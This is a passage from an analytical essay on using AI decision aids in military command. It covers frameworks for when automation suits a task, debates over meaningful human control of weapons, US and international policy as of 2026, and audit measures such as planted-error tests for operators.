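CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a framework in 2025 that covers a decision aid's scope, data and interaction with people. Commanders should ask whether the aid has a well-defined purpose, whether its training data support its conclusions, and what the people and software can do together in a given setting. The first two questions are mostly about $q$, and the third is mostly about $b$. CSET also warns that combat data are scarce. Traditional intelligence work, which draws on a richer understanding of the context, can therefore be more valuable than a trained system's analysis.

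CSET wants commanders to set when, where and in what context their units may use an aid, and to be ready to change its settings as conditions change. This is better than approving a system permanently, because the same software can be suitable one week of a war and unsuitable the next. CSET also recommends formal examinations for operators involved in lethal operations and regular certification of their units.

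Goldfarb and Lindsay divide decisions differently. By prediction they mean filling in missing information, such as what an object on a radar screen is. By judgment they mean deciding what matters and how much, such as how many civilian deaths a military gain could justify. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper, and they argue that this makes judgment more valuable, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. They sort military tasks by how much data there is and how hard the judgment is:

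| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Automation works well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

If people can specify the judgment in advance, a machine can apply it to many cases. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this to medicine, where some diagnoses lead to one clear treatment, but the right treatment for diabetes or depression depends on the patient. Their later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2021), adds that war may lack the good data and clear judgment that commercial AI depends on. Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) attributes the difference to institutions, because AI works where an organisation keeps its environment orderly, and war tends to disrupt that order.

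The task of noticing a new situation does not fit easily into Goldfarb and Lindsay's scheme. They match prediction to the "orient" step in Boyd's cycle, which would make interpretation a job for machines when data are plentiful. But they also say that people are needed to recognise when the data no longer apply. Recognising this is a different skill from deciding what matters. Someone can be very good at weighing civilian deaths against military gain and still not notice that a target record is ten years old.

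Cummings ranks tasks by the kind of thinking they require. Skills, such as keeping an aircraft level, rank lowest, followed by rules, such as following a checklist. Knowledge, which people use when no rule quite fits, ranks third, and expertise, the judgment that comes from long experience, ranks highest. Uncertainty increases with rank. Cummings considers machines best suited to skills and well-tested rules, and people best suited to expertise.

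People may not always do well at the top of this scale. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argue that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn its patterns. An experienced fire commander often meets both conditions, but a long-range political forecaster usually doesn't. Confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel equally sure whether or not the conditions are met.

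A general who faces the first attack of its kind has had no chance to practise on it. Experience may still help if the attack resembles something familiar, but rank and years of service don't guarantee good intuition. Experts develop trustworthy intuition in a regular environment with plenty of feedback, which is also roughly what a machine needs to learn. Automation therefore often works well where expert intuition is trustworthy, and in a truly new situation there may be little reason to trust either.

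### Does command require abduction?

In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue that machine learning can never be much use for command because it relies on induction, while command requires abduction, which is inference to an explanation.

Suppose an aircraft is descending towards an airfield and doesn't answer the defenders' radio challenge. Deduction applies a rule to the case. If working friendly transponders always answer, this aircraft doesn't have one. Induction generalises from past cases. If most aircraft that failed to answer were hostile, this one probably is too. Abduction looks for a possible explanation for the facts, such as a friendly pilot coming home with a dead transponder. *Creative leaps in theory* gives the example of a shopper who takes someone for an employee because of how they are dressed. The guess explains the clothes, but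 it could be wrong.

Hunter and Bowen's argument has four premises:

1. Commanders have to act on incomplete information, so command requires abduction.
2. Machine learning relies on induction.
3. The two are not interchangeable, and more data or computing power will not turn one into the other.
4. War is logically "undecidable", so rapid calculation can't determine the right choice.

According to The Daily Beast's *The Military’s Recruitment of AI Has Already Begun*, AI will be of limited use for both tactical and strategic command, except in tasks with clear rules. The article gives the Aegis system's defence of ships against missiles as a useful example.

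The first premise is reasonable. Hunter and Bowen need only show that abduction is sometimes necessary, and it is hard to see how anyone could make sense of a new kind of attack without it. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* describes deduction from an enemy's doctrine and induction from its recent operations as the foundation of military intelligence, so much of a staff's work doesn't require abduction. That is compatible with the premise, because Hunter and Bowen agree that command takes several kinds of inference.

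The second premise is the weakest, because it infers what a system can do from how engineers trained it. It fairly describes a classifier with a closed list of categories. Language models also learn from statistical patterns, but a current one can suggest why a slow aircraft isn't answering, such as a dead transponder, a lost airliner, a defector or a decoy. *Critique of impure reason*, which is about medical language models, describes abductive reasoning as forming plausible hypotheses that explain incomplete observations. The models of 2026 routinely reason abductively by that definition.

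Hunter and Bowen were writing about "narrow" AI, such as programs that play chess or fly a simulated dogfight, and regarded anything more general as science fiction. Their view was not unusual at the time. *Knowledge Engineering in Chemistry* likewise describes abduction as the form of reasoning widely thought hardest to build into AI. But the third premise, a prediction that this limit would last, has not held up well. Developers have since used far more data and computing power, and the resulting models can propose explanations.

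Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, would reply that these models only imitate reasoning. They argue that language models always make things up, and that the result sometimes happens to match reality. But a crew can test an explanation without knowing how anyone arrived at it. If the aircraft may be a friend with a dead transponder, the crew can call its base and ask who is due back, whether the idea came from a sergeant or a chatbot. Erskine and Miller are more convincing when they warn that leaders who mistake fluent output for careful deliberation may hand over decisions they ought to make themselves.

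The fourth premise gives no reason to prefer human commanders to a machine. In mathematics, a problem is undecidable if no single procedure can give the right answer in every case. If war is undecidable, human commanders can't solve it either. Hunter and Bowen cite a proof that some positions in the card game *Magic: The Gathering* can encode undecidable problems. People still play the game well, because playing well doesn't require a perfect answer to every position.

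A weaker version of the argument still holds. Picking the right explanation before a missile arrives is much harder than proposing four, and the published trials have not tested whether current models can do it with a new kind of attack. A model may also never receive the odd facts, because an earlier program has already replaced them with the label "hostile".

In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) takes nearly the opposite view to Hunter and Bowen and considers AI especially valuable for supporting abduction. He imagines a group of armoured vehicles too spread out for a defence and too irregular for an attack. The software flags the formation as odd, and soldiers suggest that it could be a feint or protecting something valuable nearby. The software then searches for radio signals and supply movements that would fit either idea. This is a sensible way to work, but the soldiers come up with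 the explanations, so the example doesn't support leaving the choice to the machine.

In terms of the break-even test, Hunter and Bowen claim that $b$ is large and will stay large. That may be true when the system has a fixed list of categories and the people have information it lacks. For general-purpose models, $b$ has to be measured, and the result could change with each new generation.

### Five uses

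The criteria give different answers for different tasks, and often for different parts of the same task.

| Use | Usual time to decide | What the machine can choose | What people should choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-second missile defence | Seconds | When to fire, once switched on | When and against what to switch it on |
| Allotting interceptors | Seconds to minutes | Which weapon goes to which threat | What each site is worth, and whether the labels make sense |
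| Automatic cyber response | Under a second to hours | Blocking and isolating its own side's computers | Any counterattack |
| Building target lists | Days or longer | What to search for, compare and flag | Whether each place is a target |
| Going to war | Minutes to months | Nothing | Everything |

**Last-second missile defence** is the best case for automatic action. Patriot and Aegis have been capable of it since the 1980s, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's *Beyond Targeting* (2026). A ballistic missile's path follows physical laws, which keeps $q$ fairly low, and an operator with ten seconds can add very little. The case is weaker for aircraft, because they are much easier to confuse with friendly aircraft and airliners, and there is often more time to check. The important human decision comes earlier, when a commander decides whether the danger of a missile attack justifies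 automatic fire in a sky that also contains friendly aircraft. That depends on how many missiles and friendly aircraft there are, as the 2003 war showed.

**Allotting interceptors** is a good task for a machine if the threats are correctly labelled. Solvers can find the best plan far faster than an officer, and asking the officer to approve each pairing of weapon and threat would mostly add delay. If the labels are wrong, a person using them to allot the weapons by hand would make the same mistake, so $b$ is probably close to zero for the allotment itself. People can contribute more by questioning the labels. They should also decide beforehand what each site is worth and how many interceptors to keep for a later attack.

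**Automatic cyber responses** vary widely in their consequences. Software that detects an intrusion can disconnect an infected computer in a fraction of a second, and someone can reconnect it if the software was wrong. A counterattack is much harder to undo, and it may hit the wrong party because attackers often work through other people's machines. Erskine and Miller warn that automated responses to cyberattacks could amount to starting a war without any leader having decided to. Disconnection also has risks, because an attacker who knows what triggers it can set it off on purpose and get the defenders to shut down their own network. A commander may therefore want to exempt the systems that a hospital or an air defence battery can't do without.

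**Compiling target lists** usually leaves time for a person to review them, and errors can kill people who pose no threat. A building's use can change while its record stays the same, as in Minab. Neither the software nor the staff can count on the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary. A machine can do much of the searching and comparing, but someone should confirm what each building is used for now, using evidence other than the record that put it on the list.

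Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue for using such software well beyond targeting, such as for keeping artillery units supplied with ammunition. This fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's view that logistics suits automation, and a delivery to the wrong unit is usually easier to correct than a strike on the wrong building. The main obstacle Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found was that much of the necessary data is kept in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. They also think the software could shorten the 72 hours that planners now need to prepare a day's air missions. Aircraft could then respond sooner to changes on the ground, but people would have less time to notice a bad target unless commanders set aside some of the time saved for checks.

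**Going to war** is the worst candidate for automation. There are few comparable cases to learn from, the judgment is about as hard as any, and an error could be irreversible. If errors outside the envelope are a thousand times as harmful as errors inside it, the threshold for $q$ in the illustrative example falls to about 0.03 per cent. Showing that $q$ was that low would take about 9,000 comparable crises without a surprise.

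Nuclear deterrence offers a serious argument for letting a machine choose. As a third War on the Rocks article explains, the strategist Thomas Schelling imagined a "little black box" that would retaliate automatically. An enemy who knew about it would have no reason to test the other side's nerve, so the threat would be clearer and the period of danger shorter. The Soviet Union built a similar system, called Perimetr. But such a box has to be right every day it is switched on. If one had been connected to the Soviet warning satellites in 1983, it might have launched in response to sunlight on clouds.

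Machines can influence a decision even when people make the final choice. AI already contributes to decisions about war through intelligence analysis, and Erskine and Miller expect it to inform those decisions much more directly. Leaders could use a model to look for facts that their advisers have missed or for another explanation of an enemy's behaviour. They usually have days to do this, so the advisers have time to write down their own assessment before they see the model's.

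## What does meaningful human control require?

Giving a person the final choice is not a safeguard if that person can only agree with the machine. Campaigners against autonomous weapons therefore demand meaningful human control. Governments accept parts of this demand but disagree about what "meaningful" means. Most of their rules cover autonomous weapons but not decision aids.

### The fire button

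*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credits the phrase "meaningful human control" to Article 36, a British campaign group. In 2013 the British government had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 replied in *Killer Robots* (2013) that this promise meant little without a definition, because somebody always sets at least some limits on a weapon's mission.

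British military doctrine at the time described an unmanned aircraft that looks for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The supervisor could lawfully authorise an attack if they believed, on the information available, that it was legal. Letting the aircraft fire by itself would then be "only a small technical step". If the supervisor knows only what the aircraft has reported, that step would also remove little human thought from the attack.

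Article 36 proposed three requirements for every attack:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners need to know what else is in the target area, why the system suggested this object, what the mission is for and what the weapon will do there.
- **Action.** A person has to take a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to answer for the result.

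The second requirement seems to rule out veto mode, in which the machine fires unless someone objects, but that depends on what counts as one attack. If a Patriot crew switches to automatic mode and the system launches at twelve missiles, the crew has taken a positive step for the raid as a whole but not for each launch. Article 36 accepts that one attack may include several targets, but says control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely consideration.

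The information requirement is harder to meet, and it applies to decision aids as much as to autonomous weapons. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) describes a hypothetical person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else. That person takes a positive step each time and could be held accountable, but controls nothing.

### Tracking and tracing

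The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the idea more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which sets two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

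Tracking depends on what would happen if the facts were different. Suppose an officer has twelve seconds to approve a missile strike on a building. The screen shows the building's location, the proposed missile and the label "arms store". The officer would never knowingly attack a clinic. But if the building had become a clinic last year and nobody had updated the record, the screen would look the same and the officer would approve the strike. So the officer and the software together fail to track the officer's reason for refusing to attack a clinic.

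An officer with an hour but only the same record to consult would probably approve the strike too. A twelve-second approval can be acceptable if other people checked the targets earlier. If an analyst had looked at new images that morning and removed every building with signs of civilian use, the clinic would probably never have reached the officer's screen. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account allows for this because it applies to the whole arrangement of people and machines, not just to the person who approves the strike.

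The same officer may also fail the tracing condition. Their name is on the approval, but they may not know how old the records are or how often the software is wrong. If nobody else knows either, nobody meets the condition. If the commander who allowed twelve seconds per target does know, responsibility traces to them.

An arrangement can meet one condition without the other. A missile defence system might reliably stop missiles and spare airliners even after every engineer who understood it had retired. It would track the right reasons, but nobody could properly answer for a failure. A commander who knowingly attacks using outdated target records can answer for the result, but the system still doesn't respond to what the buildings are now. Commanders reportedly did something like this before the strike on the school in Minab.

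Neither condition solves the problem of new threats. Engineers can test whether a system holds fire when a friendly code appears, or when a building has a website with a school timetable, but not how it responds to a fact nobody has thought to vary. A system can therefore pass every tracking test they run and ignore the one fact that matters in a new kind of attack.

### The American standard

The United States uses a different phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, last updated in January 2023. The directive's main safeguard, described in a U.S. Department of Defense notice, is that senior officials review such weapons before development and again before deployment. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

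Breaking Defense reports that the 2023 version added an exemption from this review for weapons that protect unmanned vehicles, provided that an operator supervises the weapons and they target equipment, not people.

How much human control is appropriate can vary with the situation, which makes some sense, because a battery crew under missile attack can't give each target as much thought as planners can give a building. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that American representatives at talks in Geneva in March 2026 would not accept fixed thresholds that could constrain military operations. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition of faith groups objects that the directive's central terms are deliberately vague, that officials can waive its safeguards, and that the defense secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress.

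That last point became more pressing in 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo in January "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. In April the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes a passage from the doctrine about moving from systems in which humans initiate actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This sounds like a move from approval mode to veto mode, although the passage is about the future. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

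On 5 June, President Trump ordered an update of the directive. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego says that the Pentagon had 90 days to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The deadline fell in early September, but *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still cited the 2023 version about two weeks later. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new one since.

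The 2023 directive covers some decision aids. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that finds and identifies possible targets for an operator to choose from, so it covers a Patriot battery in approval mode. But software that compiles a target list for a headquarters isn't a weapon, even if people use the list to aim hundreds of missiles. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process they can use AI.

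Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the spread of AI through ordinary military operations is now a more urgent problem than autonomy. The events of 2026 support this view, since neither the Minab strike nor the false report about the Chinese ship is known to have involved an autonomous weapon. Vincent's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Gallego asked the Pentagon how the updated directive would deal with recommendations from decision aids.

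Members of Congress have proposed their own rules. A Senate bill would put human judgment into law, although NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that it doesn't specify what that judgment would involve. A House bill introduced in July goes further and would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). It is one of the few proposals that deal directly with decision aids.

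### The Red Cross and nuclear weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the types of target, the area and the duration, along with an effective way to switch the weapon off. According to the newspaper *Al Bayan*, one of the Committee's reasons for treating people differently is that a fighter who drops a weapon and surrenders becomes protected within seconds, and recognising this may require understanding a gesture in context.

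These proposals don't apply to decision aids. The Red Cross believes a drone can use AI to find its way and still leave the attack to its operator, as long as the operator picks the target and gives the order to fire. It addresses military AI more broadly in a separate submission to the UN Secretary-General.

The United States and China have agreed on a much narrower point. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi, meeting in Peru, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a political statement, not a treaty, and it includes no way to check that either side complies. A "little black box" that would retaliate by itself would be inconsistent with it. But the statement doesn't mention the software that warns leaders of an attack, so a president who ordered a nuclear strike because of a false warning would still be complying with it.

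### The Geneva decision

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a 1980 treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 21 November 2026, they agreed to begin drafting rules.

According to *Al Bayan*, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a protocol to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. About 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, arguing that existing law is enough. The convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so any of the three could block the proposal.

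The compromise gives a group of experts until the end of 2028 to write a text. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the group will "develop" an instrument because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". Whether the rules will be binding has not been decided. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the agreement a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted that the agreement included no mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

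The experts have also moved away from the campaigners' phrase. In recent drafts they use "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American wording with Article 36's but leaves out "meaningful".

Decision aids will probably fall outside the new rules, which concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A government could exploit this loophole by adding an approval button to an autonomous weapon and giving the operator five seconds to press it.

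| Standard | What it requires | Does it cover decision aids? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Weapons that allow appropriate levels of human judgment | Only when they are part of a weapon system |
| Red Cross proposals | Bans on some autonomous weapons, limits on the rest | No |
| US-China statement (2024) | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Not mentioned |
| Geneva decision (2026) | Two years of drafting | Probably not |
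| House bill (2026) | Human oversight, and a non-AI check on AI-generated targets | Yes, if it becomes law |

### Is the term too vague?

The most common complaint about meaningful human control is that its meaning is unclear. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues point out in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that the term still has no universal definition or common technical standard. A government can therefore endorse it without changing anything it does.

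However, the existing definitions overlap a good deal. Hepworth and colleagues take four common elements from earlier reviews: trained operators who get clear information, a real chance to intervene, a reliable and well-tested system, and accountability from design to retirement. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) list similar requirements: informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and proper testing and training. Horowitz later led the Pentagon's work on the 2023 directive, so the two traditions are closer than their terminology suggests.

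The law of war also depends on vague words. Commanders have to take "feasible" precautions and avoid "excessive" harm to civilians, and few people want to abolish these rules because they set no numerical limit. But lawyers can give such words some meaning by arguing over known cases. This is much harder with human control, because armies rarely disclose what an operator saw or how long they had to decide.

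A vague standard is tolerable if someone can measure the things it depends on. Several are quite easy to measure, as this section later shows.

### Control at machine speed

Another objection, from Hepworth and colleagues, is that direct human supervision cancels the speed that makes autonomy useful and needs a continuous radio link, which an enemy can jam. The point about speed is plainly right for missile defence.

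The usual reply is that people can exercise control earlier, by limiting where, when and against what a weapon may act. Article 36's memo gives the example of an artillery shell whose sensors search a small area for signs of a target, such as the heat of a vehicle's engine. A tractor or a school bus might show the same signs. But the commander chooses the search area shortly before firing, and the search is short, so they can be expected to know what else is there.

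Suppose 30 civilian vehicles an hour pass through each square kilometre. A weapon that searches one square kilometre for two minutes will encounter about one of them, and a weapon that patrols 20 square kilometres for six hours will encounter about 3,600. If each weapon mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a military one, the first will probably never make the mistake, while the second will make it three or four times in a single patrol. The software is equally accurate in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the limits on area and time.

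A time limit on permission to fire also means that someone has to look at the situation again before renewing it. If permission lapses after 30 minutes, a commander who is confused or out of contact will let it expire, and the weapon will stop firing. This gives automatic fire some of the safety of approval mode without requiring anyone to approve each launch.

Limits set in advance depend on the commander's forecast of what will happen within them. A road that is empty at eight in the morning may be full of refugees at half past. A limit on target type also works only if the software can recognise the type. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that its software had classified as an anti-radiation missile, so a limit of "anti-radiation missiles only" would not have protected the aircraft. Early limits reduce the number of unexpected situations a weapon will encounter, but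 they provide no guidance for handling the rest.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish raised a different worry in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), arguing that the human operator of a highly automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

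For example, an Army board recommended reprimanding the Patriot tactical director over the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003, although a false track and a confusing pair of switches had done much to cause it.

Rules about human control could make this worse. If a law requires a person to approve every attack, that person can always be blamed, and everyone else has less reason to fix the system. Article 36's accountability requirement is partly open to this criticism because it covers the people who assess the information and execute the attack, but not the people who decided how much time they would have. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions" (quoted in Lyngaas). That statement can be true even when the operator has no practical way to refuse.

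Hepworth and colleagues respond to the related worry that nobody will be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. They argue that a chain of human decisions always leads to the weapon's deployment, so there is always a chain of responsibility. This is correct, but Elish's concern is who in that chain gets the blame.

The tracing condition offers a better answer because it focuses on who understood the system and could have changed the result. If an operator had ten seconds and no other source of information, an inquiry should look mainly at whoever set that time limit. An army could make this easier by recording who chose the pace of an operation, just as it records who approved each target. It could also protect operators who refuse, since an officer who expects a reprimand for delaying a strike will rarely use their formal authority to say no.

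### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with meaningful human command. They base it on mission command, a philosophy that goes back to the Prussian army and has been adopted by NATO. A commander explains an operation's purpose, general method and intended result, and lets subordinates work out the details. Under meaningful human command, the subordinate may be a machine that acts by itself within the commander's intent.

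The term comes from Devitt (2023), who used it slightly differently. Devitt proposed "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients say beforehand how doctors should treat them if they can no longer speak for themselves. A commander would similarly specify what a weapon may do in a range of situations.

Mission command has an advantage when things go wrong. Suppose a lieutenant has orders to hold a bridge so that refugees can cross. If the refugees take another road, the lieutenant can see that holding the bridge no longer helps them and move the platoon to protect them. A drone with orders to attack vehicles near the bridge would stay there. If a machine understood the commander's purpose, it could cope with surprises that no list of limits covered.

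Mission command, however, works because of what human subordinates bring to it. Hepworth and colleagues compare its principles across several Western armies and, drawing on earlier work, assess whether each can apply to a machine. They answer yes for competence and accepting risk, "Yes and No" for shared understanding, the commander's intent, orders and initiative, and no for mutual trust. The five principles without a clear yes are most of what a commander relies on when a subordinate is out of contact and the plan has stopped making sense.

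Current language models can infer the purpose of an order much better than the software most of this literature addresses, so the idea may become more practical. But someone would have to test it with orders whose wording and purpose call for different actions, as in the bridge example, before trusting a weapon to distinguish between the two.

The case against control also rests on a narrow definition of it. Hepworth and colleagues define control as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require an operator at the moment of attack, and Article 36 accepts limits on area and time as a form of control. Much of what Hepworth and colleagues call command would fit these broader definitions. Their proposal mainly gives up the requirement that somebody has time to step in, which is a large concession if the machine's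 assessment of the situation is wrong.

They also write that it would be hard to name a fully autonomous weapon that has been successfully deployed. That depends on what "fully" means, since Patriot has been able to fire by itself for decades. In any case, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's page for a congressional hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists a *New York Times* report from August 2026 about a drone that killed three Ukrainians while AI alone guided it.

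### What an auditor could measure

An auditor with access to a targeting system could replace much of the argument about "meaningful" with five measurements.

**Time per decision** is the easiest to measure, because the software can log when a recommendation appears and when someone approves it. But averages can mislead. If an officer handles 100 targets, approving 90 in ten seconds each and spending ten minutes on each of the other ten, the average is 69 seconds, even though no decision took close to that long. The auditor should look at the whole spread of times and compare it with how long a proper check takes.

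**Independent information** is the share of approvals for which someone consulted evidence other than what produced the recommendation. That evidence helps only if it could be right when the original evidence is wrong. The House bill's requirement for a non-AI source is similar but doesn't ensure this. The outdated record of the Minab school, for example, would have counted as a non-AI source and confirmed the mistake.

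The rate at which an operator refuses the software's recommendations means little unless the auditor knows roughly how often the software is wrong. An operator who never refuses may have excellent software or may not be checking its recommendations. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the operator refuses only ten, the operator has accepted at least 90 wrong ones. Setting a target for refusals would be a mistake, because operators could meet it by refusing at random.

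**Detection of planted errors** is the most direct test. The auditor adds false recommendations to an exercise and counts how many the operator catches. Airport security services do something similar when they project images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of real bags. Let $r_w$ be the share of wrong recommendations that the operator refuses, and $r_s$ the share of sound ones. A simple score is

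$$r_w - r_s$$

An operator who approves everything or refuses everything scores zero, because the decision doesn't depend on whether the recommendation is right. The score can also show whether a change helps. In the chatbot experiment, payment and feedback raised the score from 8 percentage points to 34.

The auditor would need a fair number of planted errors. An operator who catches all of 20 could still be missing up to 14 per cent of such errors (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). With 60, the limit falls to about 5 per cent. The errors should also be of many kinds, including some that the software's designers didn't choose. Even then, a good score is weaker evidence of how the operator would handle an attack that nobody has imagined.

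**Records** make the other four possible. For each decision, they should show what was on the operator's screen, which version of the software produced it, what else the operator opened, and who set the time available. At present, even a record of whether AI was used may be missing. Hehir (2026) says in the opinion article *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that the Pentagon, when asked about strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, replied that it could not determine whether AI had been used.

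### What armed forces publish

No armed force appears to publish any of these figures for its targeting systems. In September 2026, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. According to Oliverio's account of the hearing, they warned that a person can hold formal responsibility without the time or information to exercise it. The account doesn't cite any military data on how long operators take or how often they refuse, which would be the obvious way to test the warning.

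A week later, Briseño (2026) reported in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* that Democratic lawmakers had written to defense officials with a similar concern, that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it.

Outsiders can't read most of the rules. The latest American targeting doctrine available to the public dates from 2018, according to Bloomberg. Congress does get some information, and Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* concerns notifying it of waivers under Directive 3000.09. But a waiver shows only that officials skipped a review, not how operators use the systems that passed one.

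Armies have a legitimate reason for some of this secrecy. If an enemy knew that a crew spends eight seconds on each track and catches only half of the planted errors when tracks arrive faster than that, it could work out how many decoys to send. This justifies keeping the raw numbers from the public, but not from an inspector with a security clearance. The inspector could publish whether each system met a minimum standard and release the detailed figures once the army had replaced the software or retrained the crews.
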